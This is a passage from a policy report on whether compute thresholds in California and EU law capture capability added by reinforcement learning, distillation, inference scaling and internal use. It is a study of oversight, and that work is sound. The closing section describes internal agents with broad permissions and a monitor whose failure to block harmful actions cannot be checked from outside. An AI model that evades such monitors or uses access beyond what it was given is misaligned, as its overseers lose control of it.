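Heim and Koessler's filter works if models with more training compute are generally more capable. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, a less capable model it had released less than a year earlier. A threshold between the two totals would have covered GPT-4.5 and exempted GPT-5.

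Epoch AI did not expect the fall in training compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 to last, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more than GPT-4.5. It cited an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would soon use as much compute as the rest of training, and further growth in it would raise the total about as fast as growth in pre-training. Epoch AI also noted that these totals cover only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the company probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though the final run used less.

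xAI seems to have been the first company to use as much compute on post-training as on pre-training. It said it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. A chart in the Grok 4 launch video in July 2025 suggested that reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as pre-training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, estimates that Grok 4's post-training used about 10^26 FLOP, which alone would reach the American threshold.

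The compute estimate depends on whether the chart compares operations or chip time. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training because the model spends much of the run generating its attempts. In its estimates for other models, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5–20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15–35% in pre-training. Epoch AI separately estimates that Grok 4's training took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. If half of those hours went to reinforcement learning, it used between 2×10^25 and 9×10^25 FLOP, somewhat less than Ord's figure. For the example model, the total would be 7.2×10^25 FLOP with an equal number of operations and 5.4×10^25 with equal chip time at half the efficiency, both below 10^26.

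Some developers have since gone past parity. In early 2026, the code editor company Cursor disclosed that its model Composer 1.5 used more compute on reinforcement learning than on pre-training the base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing agency's post and not a strong source. Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, using what a Moonshot statement calls "continued pretraining & high-compute RL training" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Cursor used the same approach for Composer 2.5, which ranked third on an index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Neither California's count nor the European one-third test necessarily catches work that two companies split like this.

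### How far reinforcement learning can go

Ord argues that reinforcement learning gives very little improvement per operation, and that it seemed to need little compute only because developers started from almost none. His evidence comes from two charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1, which show scores on AIME, an American maths competition. Using 100 times as much compute at the time of use raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. At that rate, a rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later chart for o3 shows a similar trend, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

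Ord then compares this with pre-training, using earlier estimates suggesting that a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute has about the same effect as a 100-fold increase in training compute. He concludes that matching a 100-fold increase in pre-training, roughly the step between one GPT generation and the next, would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. The likely reason is that a model gets a correction at every token in pre-training, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), also by Ord, estimates that a model learns 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training from reinforcement learning than from pre-training.

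If a million-fold increase in reinforcement learning is worth a 100-fold increase in pre-training, then a tenfold increase is worth about 2.2-fold. The table applies this rule to the example model, starting with reinforcement learning at 1% of pre-training. The last column assumes that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises scores by twice as much as Ord thinks.

| RL compute (FLOP) | Total training compute (FLOP) | Growth in total since first row | Equivalent growth in pre-training, Ord's rule | Equivalent growth in pre-training, twice the slope |
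|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6×10^23 | 3.6×10^25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.6×10^24 | 4.0×10^25 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 3.6×10^25 | 7.2×10^25 | 2 | 4.6 | 22 |
| 3.6×10^26 | 4.0×10^26 | 11 | 10 | 100 |

Up to the third row, the gain grows faster than total compute, and the model stays below the Californian threshold. Another 3.6×10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning would bring the total to 1.08×10^26 and put the developer under the Californian law, although by Ord's rule this doubling of reinforcement learning is worth only about a quarter more pre-training. Going from the third row to the fourth multiplies the total by 5.5, for a gain equivalent to multiplying pre-training by 2.2. If Ord is right, the counting gap from reinforcement learning therefore closes once post-training compute passes pre-training compute, and after that the total overstates the gain. The table leaves out the initial jump from a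 plain model to a reasoning model, which takes almost no compute.

Ord wrote in October 2025 that another tenfold increase might still be affordable but would end cheap scaling. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of his analysis but not the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, so Ord had to estimate the slopes from a few unlabelled points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one set of experiments, a newer method called Scaled RL had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a standard method, although at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had little reason to use compute efficiently while reinforcement learning was a small part of the budget, and that developers have probably improved their methods and training tasks since.

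The disagreement matters a lot for thresholds because, with twice the slope, a developer that went from 1% to parity would get the equivalent of 22 times the pre-training for a doubling of the total. Public data aren't enough to determine which column is closer to the truth, because developers don't publish their training curves. A law that required separate figures for pre-training and post-training compute would at least let regulators track the split, which a single total hides.

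### Passing capability from one model to another

A developer can also use distillation to give a small model, the student, some of the capability of a larger one, the teacher. The teacher may have needed a great deal of trial and error to reach its solutions, but the student trains on the finished text and can learn something from every token. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training on a teacher's detailed explanations produces a gain of about ten across a range of tests, using about 2.5% of the student's original training compute.

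Synthetic data, meaning training material that a model generates, works in a similar way but can also go into pre-training. Ord describes a possible method for maths or programming, in which a reasoning model produces many proofs and programs, software checks them, and the developer adds the best ones to the data for the next base model. The internet still has about 30 times as much text as went into GPT-4, but good text is scarcer, and a strong model with plenty of time to reason can produce more of it. OpenAI may have trained o3 on data from many runs of o1, according to reports that Ord cites. If developers mainly use synthetic data for larger pre-training runs, thresholds will keep working, because training compute will rise with capability.

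The compute behind a small distilled model is harder to count. Epoch AI asked in 2025 whether it should include the compute used to train the teacher, the larger model that generated the small model's training data. The European rules count the compute used to generate the data, which brought the small distilled model in the previous section to 5.2×10^24 FLOP. Adding the 3.6×10^25 FLOP used to pre-train the teacher would bring it to 4.1×10^25, well over the European threshold. But a developer can use one teacher to train hundreds of small models, and counting the teacher's full compute toward each would put harmless small models under the same duties as the largest ones. A company that buys a teacher's outputs from another developer may also not know how much compute went into the teacher.

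Distillation does not transfer all of the teacher model's capability. Epoch AI suspects that models below some minimum number of parameters cannot have strong general abilities, however good their teacher. Heavily distilled models also tend to fail more easily on unfamiliar tasks, and they do unusually well on standard tests, so test scores probably overstate how much capability is transferred.

### Iterated distillation and amplification

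A developer could in principle train a model using a stronger version of itself as the teacher. Iterated distillation and amplification does this by repeating two steps. Amplification lets the model use much more inference compute than usual, so it performs better. Distillation then trains a new version to match that performance without the extra compute. The new version becomes the starting point for the next round.

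DeepMind used this process for AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, and Ord goes through the steps.

1. The developers start with a network, M0, that looks at a position, suggests moves and estimates who will win. M0 has random parameters, so at first it knows nothing about the game.
2. They amplify M0 with a search algorithm that calls the network thousands of times to look many moves ahead. Two amplified copies play 25,000 games against each other.
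3. They train the network to suggest the moves that the search chose and to predict who won. The result, M1, plays better than M0 without searching, though not as well as M0 with the search.
4. They amplify M1 with the same search, play another 25,000 games and train M2, and so on.

After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. It levelled off after 40 days and 29 million games, which Ord calculates was about 1,160 rounds. By then its estimated Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, was 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and a little over 3,000 for the best humans. Without any search, the final network had a rating of 3,055. The loop had therefore brought a network that began with random moves to professional strength, but most of the full system's lead over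 the best humans depended on search during play.

For language models, a developer would start with a model like GPT-4o, have it reason at length, and train the next version to give answers of the same quality without the long reasoning. Ord thinks each round might take much less time than the interval between pre-training runs, but he isn't sure the method will work. The gains may level off quickly, each round may require a larger model, or the engineering may take years. The method may also work only in fields like maths and coding, where a program can check the answer. Every game of Go has a clear winner under the rules, but most of what people ask of language models has no such test. In October 2025, Ord noted that no laboratory had visibly made the method work for language models.

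The more compute each round uses, the fewer rounds the loop takes to reach a reporting threshold. Suppose the example model generates 10^12 tokens in each round and then trains on them. Generating them takes 4×10^23 FLOP and training on them takes 1.2×10^24 FLOP, so each round adds 1.6×10^24 FLOP to the model's total if the law counts both. The total would reach 10^26 FLOP after 40 rounds. With a tenth as many tokens per round, it would take 400 rounds, and the developer could have a much more capable model well before then.

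*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) is the most detailed recent look at whether developers are doing this. Ruiloba Portilla wrote it on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. He found two trends that would reduce the compute the loop needs. One is that language models have become smaller relative to the size that the "Chinchilla" scaling laws recommend for the compute used to train them. The ratio of actual to recommended size falls by about 42% a year, or by half every 15 months. A developer can use the example model's 3.6×10^25 FLOP to train a model half the size on twice as many tokens, and the smaller model then needs half as much compute for each token it generates.

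The cost of using models has also fallen sharply. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running a standard set of tests at a given level of performance falls by a median factor of 73 a year. This estimate is very uncertain. His weighted average is 32,000, or 27 without the group of results distorted by o1. Epoch AI estimates a much lower factor of 5 to 10 a year for the cost of reaching a given capability. Even at that rate, synthetic reasoning that costs $1 million to produce today would cost $100,000 to $200,000 in a year's time.

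Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the preconditions for the loop are in place but that his data cannot show the loop itself. Companies that serve millions of customers have a commercial reason to want small models that are cheap to run, so both trends would look much the same if nobody were running the loop. Cheaper inference may also be partly due to ordinary one-step distillation. Better evidence would be the share of a model's training data that earlier versions generated, along with the number of rounds, but neither California nor the EU requires developers to publish those figures.

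### A separate limit on post-training

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes disagreement over whether a threshold should count post-training compute at all. Adding it to one total has the weakness described above, because a large pre-training run can hide it. A separate limit avoids this problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes one in a draft treaty written for MIRI's Technical Governance Team. The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP, and developers would need approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI and lists only this one as having a numerical limit on post-training.

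The limit is meant to stop people from making large improvements to existing models. In mid-2025 there were already 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download, so a treaty couldn't stop people from using them. To apply the limit to these models, the draft treats any training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training.

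A law could use the same number to trigger reporting instead of a ban. The rule would cover the example model's first step in reinforcement learning, which uses 1% of pre-training compute, or 3.6×10^23 FLOP, even though that step barely changes the total. It would also apply to a company that post-trains someone else's model. For a company modifying the example model, the European one-third test only takes effect at 1.2×10^25 FLOP, which is 120 times higher.

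A law with only the 10^23 FLOP limit would miss the improvements that take the least compute, however. Fine-tuning the example model to use tools, at 0.1% of pre-training, takes 3.6×10^22 FLOP, which is below that limit but would still need approval under the treaty. The draft also applies the limit to each run separately, so a developer could divide its post-training into several smaller runs. The approval requirement would expose most attempts to do this, unless the developer kept every run below 10^22 FLOP. And a developer that distils a large model into a new small one is pre-training the new model, so the 10^23 limit wouldn't apply. Training a student with 2×10^10 active parameters on 5×10^12 tokens takes 6×10^23 FLOP, which the treaty would allow with approval, regardless of how capable the teacher was.

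Any fixed limit also becomes less effective as methods improve. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about 60-fold a year. The estimate depends on subjective weights and covers total training compute, not post-training alone. If post-training improved at the same rate, a gain that took 10^23 FLOP this year would take under 2×10^21 next year. Scher and colleagues would respond by banning much of the research that produces such improvements and letting an international body change the limits, but a reporting law could only allow for changing the limits.

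The limit would also be hard to enforce from outside. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so they would reach 10^23 in about ten weeks. The treaty handles this by putting all larger groups of chips under international monitoring. At the 2024 prices Heim and Koessler used, renting the chips for 10^23 FLOP costs only about $70,000, so a law with that trigger would cover many universities and small firms that pose little danger. Lawmakers could exempt most of them by limiting the duty to models with more than, say, 10^25 FLOP of pre-training, but that would also exempt a developer that had cut pre-training to 3.6×10^24 FLOP and made up the difference with reinforcement learning.

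## Capability added by computing at the time of use

A model's training total includes post-training compute but not the compute used for inference at deployment. The importance of this omission depends on how much capability the extra compute adds and how soon the gains stop.

### Longer reasoning, repeated attempts and agents

The simplest way to use more compute on a question is to let the model write more before it answers. Each token takes another pass through the network, so ten times as much reasoning takes about ten times as much compute. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Ord compares pre-training to giving an employee more years of education, and inference scaling to giving the same employee 100 minutes to write a report instead of ten. He says a preview version of o3 wrote as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve one puzzle that his ten-year-old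 could do in a couple of minutes.

A developer can also run the model many times on the same problem and keep the best result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a better than 99% chance in 500. But the extra attempts only help someone who can tell which one succeeded. A program can test code or check a formal proof. For an essay or a diagnosis, a person or another model has to choose, and errors in choosing limit the gain. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified mathematical version of this set-up and finds that extra attempts do more than extra training when the judge is good and the task is easy enough.

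Agents can work on one task for hours, and someone with a fixed budget can use it for one long session or split it among several. *Infrathon* (2026) compared the two approaches on six tasks in optimising AI infrastructure, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and giving each approach the same number of chip-hours. One long run won nine of the 12 comparisons, including all four that involved a whole system. On the smallest tasks, the best of four short runs scored 2.6% higher than the long run.

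*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with 100,000 to 100 million tokens, using Elo ratings to compare the quality of their solutions. An Elo gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If one side makes ten times as many independent attempts as the other, it is ten times as likely to produce the best one, so independent attempts gain 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. The agents kept improving over the whole range, but the gain from extending a session shrank after a peak and eventually fell below 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens. From then on, starting again improved results more than continuing the session.

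Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, generated more than 30 billion tokens with eight open models and found that no single strategy worked best in every case. For a given type of model, though, the best result always improved as the compute budget grew.

### Which tasks gain most

Ord expects the largest gains on tasks whose solutions can be verified objectively, such as some maths and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time or a lot of methodical reasoning. Checking picks out one good attempt among many bad ones and lets an agent correct its mistakes as it works. Long tasks benefit because they have many points at which a single mistake can spoil the rest. If a task has 30 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it will finish correctly about 21% of the time. If the model can check each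 step and retry once, its chance of getting each step right rises to 99.75%, and its chance of finishing correctly rises to about 93%. This takes at most twice the compute, plus the compute used for the checks.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found large gains on hacking tasks, where success rates rose steadily with the token budget. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only with 10 million tokens or more, in some cases 50 million. On software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. But according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, every model stopped improving on HealthBench, a test of medical questions, within the standard budget, and AISI thinks extra compute does little where feedback is missing or slow.

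The tasks that gain most from extra inference include some that regulators fear, such as cyberattacks, because an attacker learns at once whether a break-in has worked. Biological experiments can take weeks, so on AISI's account extra inference should help less with them. Ord is less reassuring about this. He gives information needed for chemical or biological weapons as an example of what someone might want from a handful of very expensive answers.

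### Ord's argument

Ord first made the argument in February 2025, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). It has four premises.

1. Laws use training compute to separate the few models that may be dangerous from the many that are not, which works as long as capability follows training compute.
2. Running a finished model with more inference compute makes it more capable and leaves its training compute unchanged.
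3. The gain can be large enough to bring a model below the threshold up to the level of models above it.
4. Someone will have enough compute, and a good enough reason, to use a model this way.

If all four premises hold, some dangerous models will be exempt. The evidence above supports the second premise, at least for tasks whose results can be checked, so the argument depends mostly on the last two.

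For the third premise, Ord uses a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

His example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, that uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, ten times the Californian threshold. His rule gives a little less. It counts each order of magnitude of inference as 0.7 of training, so 10,000 times more inference would match a model trained with about 6×10^26 FLOP, and matching 10^27 would take about 19,000 times more. But the 0.7 is uncertain, so this difference hardly affects his point.

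The fourth premise can hold even though a company pays for pre-training once and for extra inference on every task. No company could give every customer 10,000 times the normal amount of inference, but Ord points out that a company can spend 1,000 times the normal amount on a hard maths problem and the normal amount on everything else. Someone with a few important tasks could go to 100,000 times. With 100 times as much inference per task, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks, which limits how widely people can use a model this way. The danger is therefore greatest where a few successes are enough to cause harm.

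One such success can take little compute compared with training. The example model uses about 4×10^11 FLOP per token, so a 100-million-token attempt, a budget AISI has given to recent models, uses about 4×10^19 FLOP, or roughly a millionth of the model's pre-training compute. At the chip prices Heim and Koessler used for training, this would cost about $28, though probably several times more in practice because chips run inference less efficiently than training.

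Ord's October 2025 report for GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, is milder than what he wrote in February, when he said that inference scaling threatened to "break this entire approach". The October report repeats the 10^24 example but says it "complicates" the use of thresholds. Ord adds that models with a lot of training compute also benefit from inference scaling and that the most capable models will probably still be among them, so regulators need not abandon thresholds. He had already suggested in February that a second, lower threshold, perhaps at 10^24 FLOP, could apply to models whose post-training prepares them for heavy inference, though this would make the rule more complicated.

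### How much training does inference replace?

Ord took his rule partly from earlier work by Epoch AI. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, studied five techniques and fitted curves to data on four, including search in the board game Hex and repeated attempts at programming problems. They expected that on most language tasks a developer could cut training compute by about one order of magnitude by increasing inference compute by one to two. On tasks with many reasoning steps, increasing inference by two to three orders of magnitude could cut training by about two. Where answers are easy to check and failures do little harm, an increase of five to six could cut training by three to four.

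They had little confidence in that last range because it extends a fitted curve over twice the span of the data, and on an easier maths test extra attempts eventually stopped helping. They also wrote before reasoning models existed and found too little data to measure how written-out reasoning scales.

Ruiloba Portilla made a newer estimate in August 2026 from public test results. He grouped runs on four benchmarks by the tokens they used and the model's estimated training compute, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. He reports this tradeoff as 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference for one order of magnitude less training.

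His two token counts give a different figure, since 1.6 million divided by 111,300 is about 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. Both rates fall within the range of one to two that Villalobos and Atkinson gave, but the lower rate makes inference a better substitute for training. On a test of reasoning over long documents, he finds a rate of about one for models in lower bands of training compute.

Counting tokens also understates the larger model's inference compute, since each of its tokens usually takes more operations. If the number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute, as the Chinchilla scaling laws recommend, a token from the 10^25 model takes about three times as many operations as one from the 10^24 model. The smaller model would then have needed less than five times as much inference compute to match the larger one, rather than 14 times.

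At a rate of r orders of magnitude of inference for one of training, the conversion is:

equivalent training compute = training compute × (increase in inference)^(1/r)

At a rate of 1.4 and with no plateau, running the example model with 100 times its usual inference is equivalent to training it with 100^(1/1.4), or about 27, times as much compute. This raises its effective training compute from 3.6×10^25 FLOP to about 9.7×10^26 FLOP. The table repeats the calculation for other rates, and its last column gives the increase in inference needed to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and run at the usual inference budget.

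| Rate (r) | Equivalent increase in training | Equivalent training compute (FLOP) | Inference needed to match 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times | 3.6×10^27 | 2.8 times |
| 1.16 | 53 times | 1.9×10^27 | 3.3 times |
| 1.4 | 27 times | 9.7×10^26 | 4.2 times |
| 2 | 10 times | 3.6×10^26 | 7.7 times |

The estimates in the third column differ by a factor of ten, but all of them are above California's threshold. Even at the least favourable rate, less than eight times the usual inference is enough to cross it. But these figures apply only to tasks that respond to extra inference, and no single number describes the model as a whole.

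Developers can also train a model with heavy inference in mind. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws that cover both training and repeated attempts in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. They found that, for fixed pre-training and inference budgets, the best model is much smaller than the Chinchilla laws recommend and trained on many more tokens. The smaller model is weaker on each attempt but can make more attempts for the same compute, so it could outperform a conventional model with the same training compute. Their models all had fewer than a billion parameters and their tests were simple, so it isn't clear how far the result holds for large models.

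### Where the gains stop

Extra inference can substitute for only a limited amount of training compute. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* estimates that the tradeoff often holds over a few orders of magnitude, though the range may be shorter for a given task. If extra inference can replace only one order of magnitude of the example model's training compute, the model's training-compute equivalent can't exceed 3.6×10^26 FLOP, however much inference is used. That is still above the Californian threshold. Under the same limit, Ord's 10^24 FLOP model would reach only the European threshold, at 10^25 FLOP.

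Ruiloba Portilla found that scores plateaued as token use increased in every half-year of model releases he examined. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most tests they could also use more tokens before their scores stopped rising. The gain from additional tokens showed no consistent trend. He concludes that the plateaus weaken Ord's case, because there seems to be an upper limit to what inference can add at a given level of training compute.

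His data compare different models, mostly at the settings for which someone had published results. A plateau there means that the models using the most tokens were not the best ones, but a single model might still improve with more tokens. AISI has tested single models at several budgets. Its *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, tested on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network and a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. Performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of inference compute, with no plateau in the range tested. In other hacking tests, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate. Performance on hard tasks can therefore keep improving, but steady gains require exponentially larger budgets.

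*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found lower limits to the gains from extra computing. It made agents keep working until they had used up a set budget. Their accuracy usually levelled off or fell after early gains, and a few got worse from the start. An agent that has to continue after finding the right answer may abandon it, and general tasks often lack the immediate feedback of a hacking test. These differences could explain much of the disagreement with AISI's results.

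Ruiloba Portilla's closest comparison uses two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger took about nine times as much compute to train and scored higher at every setting. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much per additional token as the smaller model. On another benchmark, tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more. Each of these rates comes from only two settings, low and high reasoning effort, so an unusual score could change the ratio considerably. If he is right that larger models make better use of extra tokens on harder and longer tasks, the fixed rates in the table overstate how much small models gain on those tasks.

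He acknowledges other limits of his data. Few public results remain once he has sorted them by training compute, tokens and date. The tests lean towards science and maths, and the training figures for most closed models are estimates. He also leaves out repeated attempts with selection, the method for which Villalobos and Atkinson found the widest trade-off between training and inference compute, so his plateaus provide little evidence about that method.

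### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Epoch AI has tried much larger budgets on unsolved mathematics. Its benchmark FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or took an interest in, all open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. The tasks are long and fully checkable, so they suit inference scaling well.

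In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models each made one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300 of compute and 72 hours of working time per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, at a cost of $218 and $247. The other four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different agent set-ups. It reports that five problems were solved across all attempts, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

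Adamczewski and Bloom conclude in their benchmark paper, *FrontierMath Erdős*, that "spending more finds more". GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems in only one of three attempts, and four of its solutions cost more than $300. One of these was a disproof of a 1931 conjecture that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. GPT-6 Astra found it for $405 in the original run. Spending could go that high because Epoch AI metered it at another model's lower prices, and failed attempts actually used between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count the disproof towards the benchmark score. A test with a strict $300 limit would not have revealed this capability.

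Extra spending had no visible effect on most of the other problems. Of the 63 that GPT-6 Astra never solved, Epoch AI ran 56 to completion between two and five times each, and none of the 172 attempts produced a solution. Budgets, agent set-ups and the number of attempts per problem varied, so the results don't show how the number of solutions changes with compute. Writing proofs in Lean also adds to the cost. Epoch AI mentions an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines when it was later written in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the paper could cite.

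For compute thresholds, a more serious limitation is that only GPT-6 Astra received the larger budgets. Testing Ord's argument would require giving a model with less training compute far more inference and seeing whether it caught up. The weaker models' zero scores at $300 don't show whether it would. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. AI could therefore solve more than the five problems GPT-6 Astra solved, but without knowing how much compute the outside solutions used, it's impossible to tell how much of the difference came from better models and how much from larger budgets.

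### Whether the most capable models still exceed the threshold

Ruiloba Portilla's main reply to Ord is that more training compute raises the best performance a model can reach. In his data, models with more training compute score higher at any inference budget, so the best performance takes large amounts of both training and inference compute. Developers of large models can also buy extra inference. On this view, a small model with heavy inference might match a large one on its usual budget, but not a large one with heavy inference, so the most capable systems will still be above the threshold.

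His comparisons can't separate the effect of training compute from other advantages, since developers with large budgets also tend to have better data and methods. The two gpt-oss models are a cleaner comparison, because the same company released them on the same day, and their results support his claim. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which smaller models beat larger ones on difficult reasoning when they used inference compute optimally, but it says such gains depend on the task and the method. GPT-5 also outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks, very likely with less training compute, so more training compute doesn't always produce a better model, even among leading models.

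Even where the reply is right, how much it matters depends on the threshold's purpose. The European presumption concerns models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a ranking by training compute is useful there. California defines catastrophic risk in absolute terms, by what a model contributes to deaths and damage, and a weaker model isn't safe just because a better one exists. Suppose an attack needs the capability of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and run at its usual inference budget. By the table, the example model could reach that level with at most eight times its usual inference, if the task allows it. California would not require its developer to report on it, even if much stronger models existed by then.

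Reports on models above the threshold could still give regulators some warning, because a smaller model may be able to carry out the same attacks with more inference. But Villalobos and Atkinson argue that, on some tasks, a developer can use extra inference to simulate a model larger than any that exists. With enough inference, a model just below the threshold could then show a dangerous capability before anyone has trained a larger model that has it with an ordinary amount of inference.

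### When users buy the extra compute

Users, rather than the developer, often decide how much inference to use. OpenAI has charged customers ten times as much for access to the version of its models that uses the most inference compute. A customer can also run a model repeatedly, or build an agent around it that works for days. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it for as long as their chips allow, and the developer may never find out.

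A user could use a million times the normal amount of compute for inference without becoming a frontier developer under SB 53 or a provider under the European one-third test. Inference is also easier than training to spread across many locations, so Ord expects governments to find it harder to track by watching large data centres.

A developer can try to anticipate such use by testing its model with a large compute budget. Ord notes that the European code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to account for inference compute, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that tests with small budgets may miss capabilities that appear only with larger ones. But the developer has to choose the test budget before it knows how much compute a determined user will use.

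Villalobos and Atkinson expected commercial incentives to keep inference costs low for products with many customers. They thought much more capable high-inference versions would exist but not be available at scale. They suggested companies might keep these versions for internal use or a few customers, and might use them to speed up their own AI research.

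## AI models used only inside the company that built them

A model's training total stops rising when training ends, but the company can keep finding new uses for the model. Suppose the example model finishes training in January, at 3.6×10^25 FLOP. In February, 20 employees ask it questions. By June, 5,000 copies run day and night as agents that write code, start experiments and read the results. The training total hasn't changed, so a regulator who has only that figure cannot tell the two situations apart.

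*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes other ways a company's use of its own model can differ from public use. Developers train public versions to refuse harmful requests and add filters, but staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An in-house model may also have permission to read and change the company's code or to start training runs. Some employees can rewrite the model's standing instructions, and in some set-ups one AI system decides which others to use, with little human involvement.

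An internal model may change from week to week, because no customers depend on a stable version. If the developer fine-tuned the example model every week on its own data, using 0.1% of pre-training compute each time, the total would rise from 3.6×10^25 to only about 3.8×10^25 FLOP over a year. By then, the model could be rather different from the one described in a January risk assessment.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report about themselves

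Outsiders know little about internal use beyond what companies choose to publish. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May.

In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The figure uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. "Leads" means AL4, where a person gives a high-level instruction and supervises while the AI completes most of the task. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. Anthropic put more than 90% of the work at AL3 or AL4 and none at AL5. It used its own models to rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages. The 26% is therefore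 a rough estimate by an interested party, though rating errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise in six months.

Anthropic also said that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports. A monitoring system screens each action before the agent carries it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or at least 21,000. Another system reviews the agents' work afterwards, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and passes about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the monitor blocks so little because the agents behave well or because it misses actions it should block.

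In a sample week in July, about 6% of Anthropic's AI research compute went to safety work. The share was about 12% for research driven by AI. The company calls these figures conservative because it counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to its employees', and these evaluators could check some of the numbers.

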